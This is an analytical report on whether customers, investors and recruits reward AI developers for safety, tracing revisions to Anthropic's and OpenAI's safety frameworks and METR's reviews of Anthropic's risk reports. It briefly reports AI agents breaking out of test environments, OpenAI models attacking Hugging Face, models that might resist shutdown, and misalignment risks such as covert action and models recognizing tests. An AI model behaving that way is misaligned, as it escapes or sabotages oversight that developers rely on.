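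Businesses are a larger source of revenue, and they behaved differently. Ramp, which makes software for managing company expenses, tracks how many of its American business customers pay each AI developer. The figures below come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, *How did Anthropic do it?* and *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. The March figures, and OpenAI's for February, are calculated from the monthly changes Ramp reported.

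| Month | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 34.4% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Anthropic's share rose most in March, by 6.2 points, just after the break with the Pentagon. The publicity may have helped, but its monthly gains were already growing, from 2.8 points in January to 4.9 in February, and almost all of February came before the ban. OpenAI's share rose by 0.8 points in March, when businesses that disliked its agreement would have been leaving. Its fall in April could be a delayed reaction, since companies take time to cancel software, but its share had also fallen in January and February.

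Amodei has a different explanation for Anthropic's success with businesses. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his argument that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, businesses pay for some safety research without thinking of it as safety. A bank that wants an AI agent to follow instructions is paying for research that also makes the agent less likely to cause serious harm. The bank has no such reason to pay for filters against biological weapons, because its own staff will never trigger them.

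Customers also leave when the models disappoint. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, already doubted in May that Anthropic would keep its lead. Anthropic's sales grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz blames a run of unpopular models and a strong competing model from OpenAI, and he expected a recovery because Anthropic's next model was better. AI agents from several developers, including Anthropic, also broke out of their test environments that summer, which could have hurt Anthropic's reputation for safety. But Mowshowitz, who writes about safety constantly, attributes the slowdown almost entirely to the quality of the models.

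### Investors and the November flotation

Anthropic warned investors at length about its own product before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The main part of its draft prospectus devoted about 80 of its 261 pages to risks, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also warned that its models might resist shutdown and that new ones could arrive too quickly for it to test and protect them properly.

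American companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves, because investors can sue over dangers that a company hid. A long list can come from candid managers or cautious lawyers, so it does not show that Anthropic is more careful than SpaceX. Anthropic's spending on safety would be better evidence, but the company gave investors no figure for it. It had said separately that about 6 percent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July.

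Anthropic told investors that its public purpose and structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests and lower the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's legal duty to the public, especially if something like the Pentagon dispute drew attention to that duty.

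Investors bought the shares anyway, and Anthropic's growth gave them an obvious reason to. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. A company growing that fast could probably sell shares with almost any structure. The sale shows that investors will tolerate a safety mission when the business is doing extremely well. Evidence that they reward one would be a higher price for Anthropic than for an equally fast-growing company without the mission, but no such company exists.

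The way Anthropic presented itself suggests that it did not expect investors to pay extra for caution, since it would then have advertised its sacrifices. Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic also told investors that it would fall behind its competitors if it did not use its models to build better models.

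The voting structure matters more here than investors' preferences. Shareholders who dislike a safety decision can sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders or appoint most of the board. Anthropic can therefore be careful at investors' expense, but outside shareholders also could not stop the founders from being careless. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

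### Pay and mission among recruits

The race to the top depends more on recruits than on any other group, and money makes their choices especially hard to interpret. In 2025 Meta offered competitors' researchers very large pay packages to join it. Their responses seem like a good test of whether people value a careful employer more than money, since anyone who turned Meta down gave up a lot of it.

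Staff at Anthropic owned part of the company, which gave them a financial reason to stay. Late in 2025, investors were valuing Anthropic at $300 billion. By October 2026, the expected value was about $1.5 trillion. Ignoring any dilution from new shares, a researcher with $20 million of stock at the earlier price would have had about $100 million at the later one. Some people surely stayed for the mission, but many of them may also have expected their shares to rise. High retention therefore doesn't show that staff stayed because of safety, since a company whose shares are multiplying in value would keep most of its staff whatever they thought about it.

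Researchers who turned down Meta may have done so for reasons other than safety. Researchers also want good colleagues, plenty of computing power and a chance to work on the best models. Anthropic could offer all of these, and so could OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Gifts to charity are slightly better evidence, because they cost the giver money. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, and employees who pledge shares get special votes on certain company matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they pledge. Employees who pledge care about something besides pay, but it could as easily be global health or animal welfare as AI safety. A generous employee can also still want to build more powerful models as quickly as possible.

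### Whether the rewards go to safety

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026, the same day Hegseth gave it an ultimatum. Four days later, Claude was the most popular app in the country because Anthropic had stood up for its principles.

Refusing to help with surveillance and autonomous weapons protects people from what a government might do with today's models, while the promise to pause was about models that might help kill thousands of people or escape human control. Most of the people who downloaded Claude that weekend had probably never heard of the policy, which is long and technical, but they could understand a company saying no to the Pentagon.

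The public therefore seems to reward a reputation for principle, at least for a few weeks, when a company does something dramatic and easy to follow. Businesses reward reliable models, which supports some real safety work. The military rewarded companies that let it decide how to use their models. The value of the shares could explain the choices of recruits and investors nearly as well as the mission could.

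None of these groups has clearly rewarded a company for a costly precaution that protects strangers without improving the product. The most expensive precaution of this kind is delay. Two months before Anthropic sold its shares, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz found in the prospectus that the company would not slow down alone.

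## Whether written safety commitments have become weaker

The developers that have had written safety commitments the longest have mostly weakened their promises to delay or stop work, while adding promises to publish information about that work. A revision weakens a commitment if it allows something the old text ruled out, and strengthens it if it adds a duty. Some revisions only change how a company measures a danger, and outsiders often cannot tell whether these make the commitment weaker or stronger.

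### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of changes to its safety commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the ninth version, took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current in early November. The policy's changelog lists the main differences between the earlier versions.

| Version | Weaker | Stronger | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
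| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety margin; an ability to copy itself leads to more tests, not automatic safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Unclear |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | Unclear |
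| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Nothing | Weaker |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause | Public risk reports every three to six months; public safety goals | Weaker on stopping, stronger on reporting |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Nothing clear | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
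| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which could cut either way | Nothing clear | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 staff, not to everyone with regular clearance | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts something | Slightly weaker |

Anthropic had just failed to keep, or would soon have had to keep, several of the rules it relaxed. In October 2024, it reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Its tests in one area also lacked the required margin, which was meant to give warning while models were still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the rules doubled the time between tests and replaced the fixed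 margin with informal estimates. Anthropic's stated reasons are believable, since a rushed test can miss more than a late one and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence.

Anthropic's promise to define safety level 4 before training a level 3 model disappeared in March 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected with level 3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that its policy contained danger thresholds for level 4. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds, and the policy still had no detailed ones.

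Readers could easily have missed this change. In the March 31, 2025 entry on its web page of updates, Anthropic mentions a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but not the promise that this commitment replaced. Anthropic does state in the longer changelog inside the policy that it decided not to keep that promise.

Anthropic made the security change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The level 3 standard already did not cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change excluded all other sophisticated insiders too. Anthropic argued that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it, and that few employees were capable of theft. That may be right, but the standard no longer covers the few employees who could steal the model.

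The trust's new powers add to Anthropic's written commitments, but by August 2026 the trust had not yet requested an outside review, which Mowshowitz noted with some disappointment in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic also relies on its own employees to object if the public version of a risk report hides too much, and the July revision reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see the full report. The company said its growth and the sensitivity of some information justified the change.

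### What the policy required when Anthropic reached a threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic reached one of its most serious thresholds, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of AI itself. The policy defines doubling as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If better chips and methods would normally increase the effective scale of models ninefold in a year, doubling means about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

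*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the news came out. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice such a speed-up until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 9 it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's whole research effort. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

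Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. For a model that accelerated research this much, those would have included security against state-backed hackers. The current policy instead commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and a better internal search for ways around its safeguards. Anthropic must report on all of this, with outside review. These duties are substantial, but none requires the company to wait until it can protect the model.

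Anthropic has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead or if its competitors are careful, and the threshold might also trigger those promises. They cover models Anthropic will soon develop as well as ones it already has. But the filing does not identify the future models or give a date for them, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about its competitors.

Anthropic then did more than its policy clearly required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI for research on future models. Amodei described the accompanying six-week delay in training as a precaution, not a response to a particular risk, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic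 pune frână lansării modelelor avansate de AI*. However, the company could reverse these steps without breaking any written promise.

### Revisions by OpenAI and the other developers

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or below.

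The 2025 version removed the low and medium levels, but a score at either level had never stopped a release. Dropping persuasion from the list clearly weakened the framework. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI could have judged a model too dangerous to release because it was very good at changing people's beliefs. OpenAI now deals with that danger through its rules for users and for model behavior. The clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements when a competitor is careless also weakened the framework. But the new version strengthened the framework in other ways, by requiring internal reports on each covered model's capabilities and safeguards and by defining the remaining thresholds more precisely.

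In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own and extended its plans for misaligned models. Its February 2025 revision had been weaker in one important respect: it warned that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Unlike Anthropic, Google had never unconditionally promised to pause, so it had less to withdraw.

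The other three have shorter records. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. The final document sets unusually specific limits. For example, xAI accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information and lies in fewer than half the cases in a test of honesty. Exact limits make a broken promise easy to spot, but a model that lies in 49 percent of the test cases would still meet the honesty limit. Microsoft and Meta also published their first frameworks in February 2025. At the time, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk.

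New laws have added a second set of safety documents. In a list of complaints reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin writes that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, and that the framework contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. This would be a serious gap, because much of the danger from AI that automates research arises before a model is released.

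### Scores from outside assessors

No company earned more than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and its evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts", according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so it has strong views about what companies should do. Its grades also combine many kinds of safety practice, so a company could withdraw a promise to pause and still get a better grade by improving something else.

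In a 2025 assessment published by the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks based only on the documents. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and the Canadian company Cohere last with 8 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Seven scored zero for internal audits, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 percent.

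Researchers found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell a sensible adjustment from an unjustified weakening when a company does not publish a list of changes. A stated limit on risk helps because anyone can see when the company raises the limit.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. They come from a scheme that one of the assessors had helped to propose, which drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The assessment also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's first place doesn't show whether its commitments became weaker in 2026.

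In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani compared what sixteen companies had publicly disclosed about their conduct with eight commitments the companies made to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

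OpenAI did best on disclosed conduct, while Anthropic did best on written frameworks. The two studies used different commitments, so this does not show that either company's text misrepresents its behavior. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also score lower in the White House study. Nearly all outside scoring of AI companies has this problem, because outsiders can see only what a company publishes, and a company that publishes more tends to look more careful.

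### Kept and broken promises at Anthropic

Anthropic's own reports give a better view of its conduct, but depend on its willingness to report failures. In August 2026, it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic therefore raised its rating of that risk for the earlier period. Those filters were the clearest success of the old policy, and the promise to keep them remained in every revision, but for part of that time Anthropic did not fully meet it.

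Anthropic has also kept a promise that went beyond its policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, because it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Under the policy, crossing that threshold would require a written case that the model was safe from misalignment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a sabotage risk report for the model as promised.

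Anthropic has also met some of the goals that replaced firm commitments. One was to build an internal method of finding ways around its biological weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its paid bug-hunting program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result. However, it had stated only moderate confidence of success when it set the goal, so it had not promised something it already knew it could do.

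### METR's reviews of the risk reports

METR has checked several parts of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR had published an earlier version of the review and updated it to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

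Anthropic's 186-page August *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It bases this rating on claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the models were misaligned. The report also explains how this argument could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behavior during testing weaker evidence.

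Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

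Limited capability makes models safer, but this protection disappears as they improve. The risk could therefore rise even if Anthropic kept every promise and maintained its present standard.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

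METR had much more access for a second review in November, which covered automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public report had accurately put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but METR calculated that the private version implied 1.97. Few readers of the public report would have guessed that the figure was so close to the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private evidence, thought the company had crossed it by November. She published this view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026),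 four days before Anthropic announced the same conclusion.

Outsiders cannot settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Avoiding that is reasonable and may even be good for safety, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR.

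Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR should not be considered one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit, and that METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. METR's reviews are some evidence that it is not captive, since a captive reviewer would be unlikely to call the report far from adequate. The objection about power is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot make it stop.

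### Whether a vaguer and more candid document can be safer

Karnofsky argues that a company will be slow to admit danger if admitting it means the company must stop. If he is right, a less binding document could make the company more careful in practice.

Suppose a company builds ten equally dangerous models. Under a firm promise to halt every model it admits is dangerous, it admits the danger of only three and releases the other seven unchanged. Under a looser policy, it admits the danger of eight and adds safeguards that remove half the risk from each. The firm promise removes three models' worth of risk, and the looser policy removes four. With these numbers, the looser policy removes more risk if its safeguards remove more than three-eighths of the risk from each of the eight models.

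Events in 2026 offer some support for the first half of this argument. In February, under the old policy, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower research threshold required judgments "more subjective than we would like", and concluded that the threshold had not been crossed. After rewriting the policy, it raised its rating of misalignment risk, disclosed the gap in its filters, and announced, partly on the basis of forecasts, that it had reached the more serious research threshold. Anthropic would have had strong reasons to avoid that last announcement if making it had meant stopping work.

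But the models also became much more capable over those months, so the ratings might have risen under any policy. The November announcement came in a document for investors, who can sue if a company hides a serious risk. Securities law may therefore explain Anthropic's candour about the threshold at least as well as its new policy does. Anthropic also could have been more candid in the August report about how close it was to the threshold.

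METR's October review weakens the second half of the argument. The looser policy depends on safeguards removing much of the danger, but METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's safeguards would work well enough on a model capable of causing a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in protest, on another reason not to put too much weight on the text. Robinson thinks the industry has to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. People who do not care about the purpose of a rule will find a way around it. A good culture would make a vague policy safer, but a culture is much harder for outsiders to inspect than a policy, and it can change when the staff or owners do.

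In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic made future agreements harder, both between developers and with governments, by breaking its old promise. He accepts that Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep the promise. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because he sees little in it that would bind Anthropic against its own judgment.

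A vague policy is also hard to break, and therefore hard to enforce. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies do not make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, so sending in auditors may achieve little until they do. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what would count as a violation. A company runs much less risk of a fine if it promises to make a strong argument, and judges that argument itself, than if it promises to stop at a measurable threshold.

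## Whether competition caused the changes

Developers weakened their promises to delay or stop work while competition between them grew, but other things changed in those years too. The companies found their danger thresholds hard to measure. Some early fears may have come to look exaggerated, and American politics turned against regulation. The Pentagon pressed for fewer limits, and new laws began to require some of what companies had promised voluntarily. These causes should have affected different promises at different times, so comparing which promises were revised, and when, can partly separate their effects.

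### The reasons the companies gave

Anthropic blamed competition for its change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in February 2026 that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. He also said "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

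The admission was awkward because Anthropic's leaders had for years cited the promise as proof that the company would resist market pressure. But it is also a convenient excuse, because it shifts blame to other companies. Suppose a company that drops a promise because of its competitors has a 90 percent chance of saying so, and one that drops it for another reason has a 70 percent chance of blaming competitors anyway. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should, after hearing the company blame competitors, put the chance that competition was the real reason at only 56 percent.

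OpenAI gave no such reason for its 2025 revision. It presented the new framework as an improvement, with "stronger requirements" and a sharper focus on the most important risks. But the framework also contained the clause on careless competitors, so the company was thinking about them.

### The other explanations

If measurement was the problem, we would expect companies to redefine their thresholds and rely more on judgment, and they did both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model gets top marks on many of the company's most objective tests. This left Anthropic relying on noisy trends and the opinions of its own staff.

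But a company can promise to act at a threshold even if it can't tell whether a model has crossed it. It could assume that the model is dangerous, as several developers did in 2025. The difficulty of measuring danger therefore explains the redefined thresholds much better than it explains the withdrawn promise to pause.

It is also partly a result of competition. Newer models made Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk out of date before it finished. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks after GPT-5.4. If the industry released models more slowly, developers could wait for better evidence.

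The companies generally became more worried as they relaxed their promises, which suggests that they had not decided their early fears were exaggerated. In the Mythos system card, Anthropic calls it "alarming" that the world seems on course for superhuman AI without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's earlier decision to drop persuasion from the framework may be an exception.

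The political explanation fits the dates fairly well. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all loosened important commitments after the Trump administration took office in January 2025, and Anthropic named an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons. But Anthropic had promised to pause whether or not governments acted. The climate probably influenced Anthropic through competition, because it removed the hope that a law would soon bind Anthropic's competitors too, which made a promise to stop alone look like a bigger disadvantage.

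There is less evidence that the government pushed Anthropic into dropping its promise. Some headlines linked the new policy to Hegseth's ultimatum of the same day, but the ultimatum concerned the military's use of Claude, and Anthropic refused it. The government also sometimes imposed limits of its own. Updates on the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that an earlier model, Mythos 5, became unavailable under American export controls until the government approved restoring access for a set of American organisations.

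The changes do not fit well with the explanation that companies dropped promises because the law had made them redundant. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause at a threshold, which no law requires a company to do. California's law does require disclosure, yet Anthropic and OpenAI now publish more about risk than they used to.

Anthropic may also have promised less because it could be fined for breaking its own framework. California's law took effect at the start of 2026, less than eight weeks before the revision. But the maximum fine is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, so this was probably a minor reason at most.

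### Release dates, testing time and missing reports

Competition would be expected to weaken promises that slow a company down, especially when the company is close to its rivals. Anthropic was close to OpenAI when it revised its promises in February 2026, but it was gaining ground among business customers. That timing doesn't fit the idea that companies weaken their promises only when they fall behind, though a company that is catching up may be under just as much pressure not to stop.

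A more striking coincidence is that Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause just as it began using a model that might have tested that promise. The Mythos system card records that staff began using an early version of the model widely on February 24, the same day that Anthropic published the new policy. Anthropic considered Mythos a larger jump in ability than most of its previous releases. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

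Comparing the dates of revisions with those of competitors' releases is much less informative, because releases are so frequent. The four largest American developers made 44 releases in the year to November 18, 2026. If these had fallen on random days, any date in that year would have had about an 80 percent chance of being within a week of one.

Shorter testing would be more direct evidence of a race. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests, backed by in-depth reviews. Automation can make testing faster without making it worse, so the number of days spent on testing is only a rough measure of care. Cuts to the slow work that only people can do would be more worrying.

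OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report on April 14, 2025, and said the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The next day it published its revised framework, and The Decoder reported that the company planned to release safety reports alongside each new model. A company in a hurry might well skip a report, but OpenAI's explanation is reasonable if GPT-4.1 added no dangerous abilities. However, OpenAI itself decides which of its models count as frontier models.

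Comparing promises within one company is more useful, since they all face the same competitors and politics. Anthropic mostly relaxed promises that took time to keep and added ones that do not delay a release. Competition would produce this pattern, but a company with no competitors would also like to drop its most burdensome promises. The pattern shows that the burden of keeping a promise mattered. Competition makes delays more damaging to a company, and together with Kaplan's remarks this makes it a likely part of the reason, though nobody has measured how large a part.

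### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and kept it off general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. One flaw it found had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations received access.

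Anthropic took this precaution six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause. The company states in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the precaution.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits equal about 0.2 percent of its expected 2026 sales, and probably cost less to provide than their face value. Anthropic lost more in sales by not offering its best model to everyone, though that amount is much harder to estimate. It still had a new model to sell, Claude Opus 4.7, which it released on April 16 and described as less broadly capable than Mythos, according to Quartz (2026).

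Some sceptics doubt that Anthropic gave up much by restricting Mythos. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* argues that the company was already too short of computing power to serve its existing customers well. Limiting Mythos to customers who could pay a lot would also protect Anthropic's prices and make it harder for competitors to train cheaper models on Mythos's answers. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said its only motive was safety. AI Central reported that Altman called the restrictions "fear-based marketing".

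The general release provides evidence for both sides of the argument. On June 9, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5. Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests to a weaker model, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic had made wider access depend on safeguards from the start. This supports the safety explanation. But Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, which supports the argument about capacity and prices. The release came just over a week after Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share sale, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The filing gave the company a new reason to want higher sales.

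OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers on April 23, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute found the two models about equally capable of cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. TechCentral.ie reported that OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 more likely to refuse cyber-related requests, so the public did not get all of that ability. Still, Anthropic's restraint had kept models of this kind off the general market for little more than two weeks.

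OpenAI also moved some way towards Anthropic's approach. Ten days after Altman's complaint about marketing, it introduced restricted access of its own, according to AI Central, and by June it was giving only vetted users unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models. OpenAI had competed on speed, then adopted one of Anthropic's precautions within about a month. This makes it hard to argue that competition pushes developers in only one direction.

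### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI held back for more than two weeks in total, both because its models attacked Hugging Face in July and because Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the attack, turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. OpenAI's statements give the following order of events.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
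| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, and paused work on the model that lacked new security controls |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, and said its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was Critical |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

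The large run had therefore restarted before OpenAI settled on its highest risk rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says only that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm rating two weeks later. This differs from Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which reported on August 18 that the company had already rated Astra Critical.

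OpenAI's written commitment to halt work on a Critical model seems to have had some effect. OpenAI cited the framework in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls. The halt was partial because work that met the controls continued, and OpenAI itself decided which controls were enough.

OpenAI probably used part of the pause to catch up on safeguards it should already have had. In July, experts quoted by Fortune (2026) had questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the safeguards that its framework required for models at the lower "High" level. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

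OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. Monitoring now adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models it covers. Experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than four hours of OpenAI's expected 2026 sales. The delay to Astra may have cost much more, but OpenAI still released the model 27 days after its first warning.

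Anthropic did not join the pause. It had said on August 14 that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on September 1, two days before Astra came out, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to fall behind.

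Competition for staff also gave it a reason to slow down. Several of its senior safety people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

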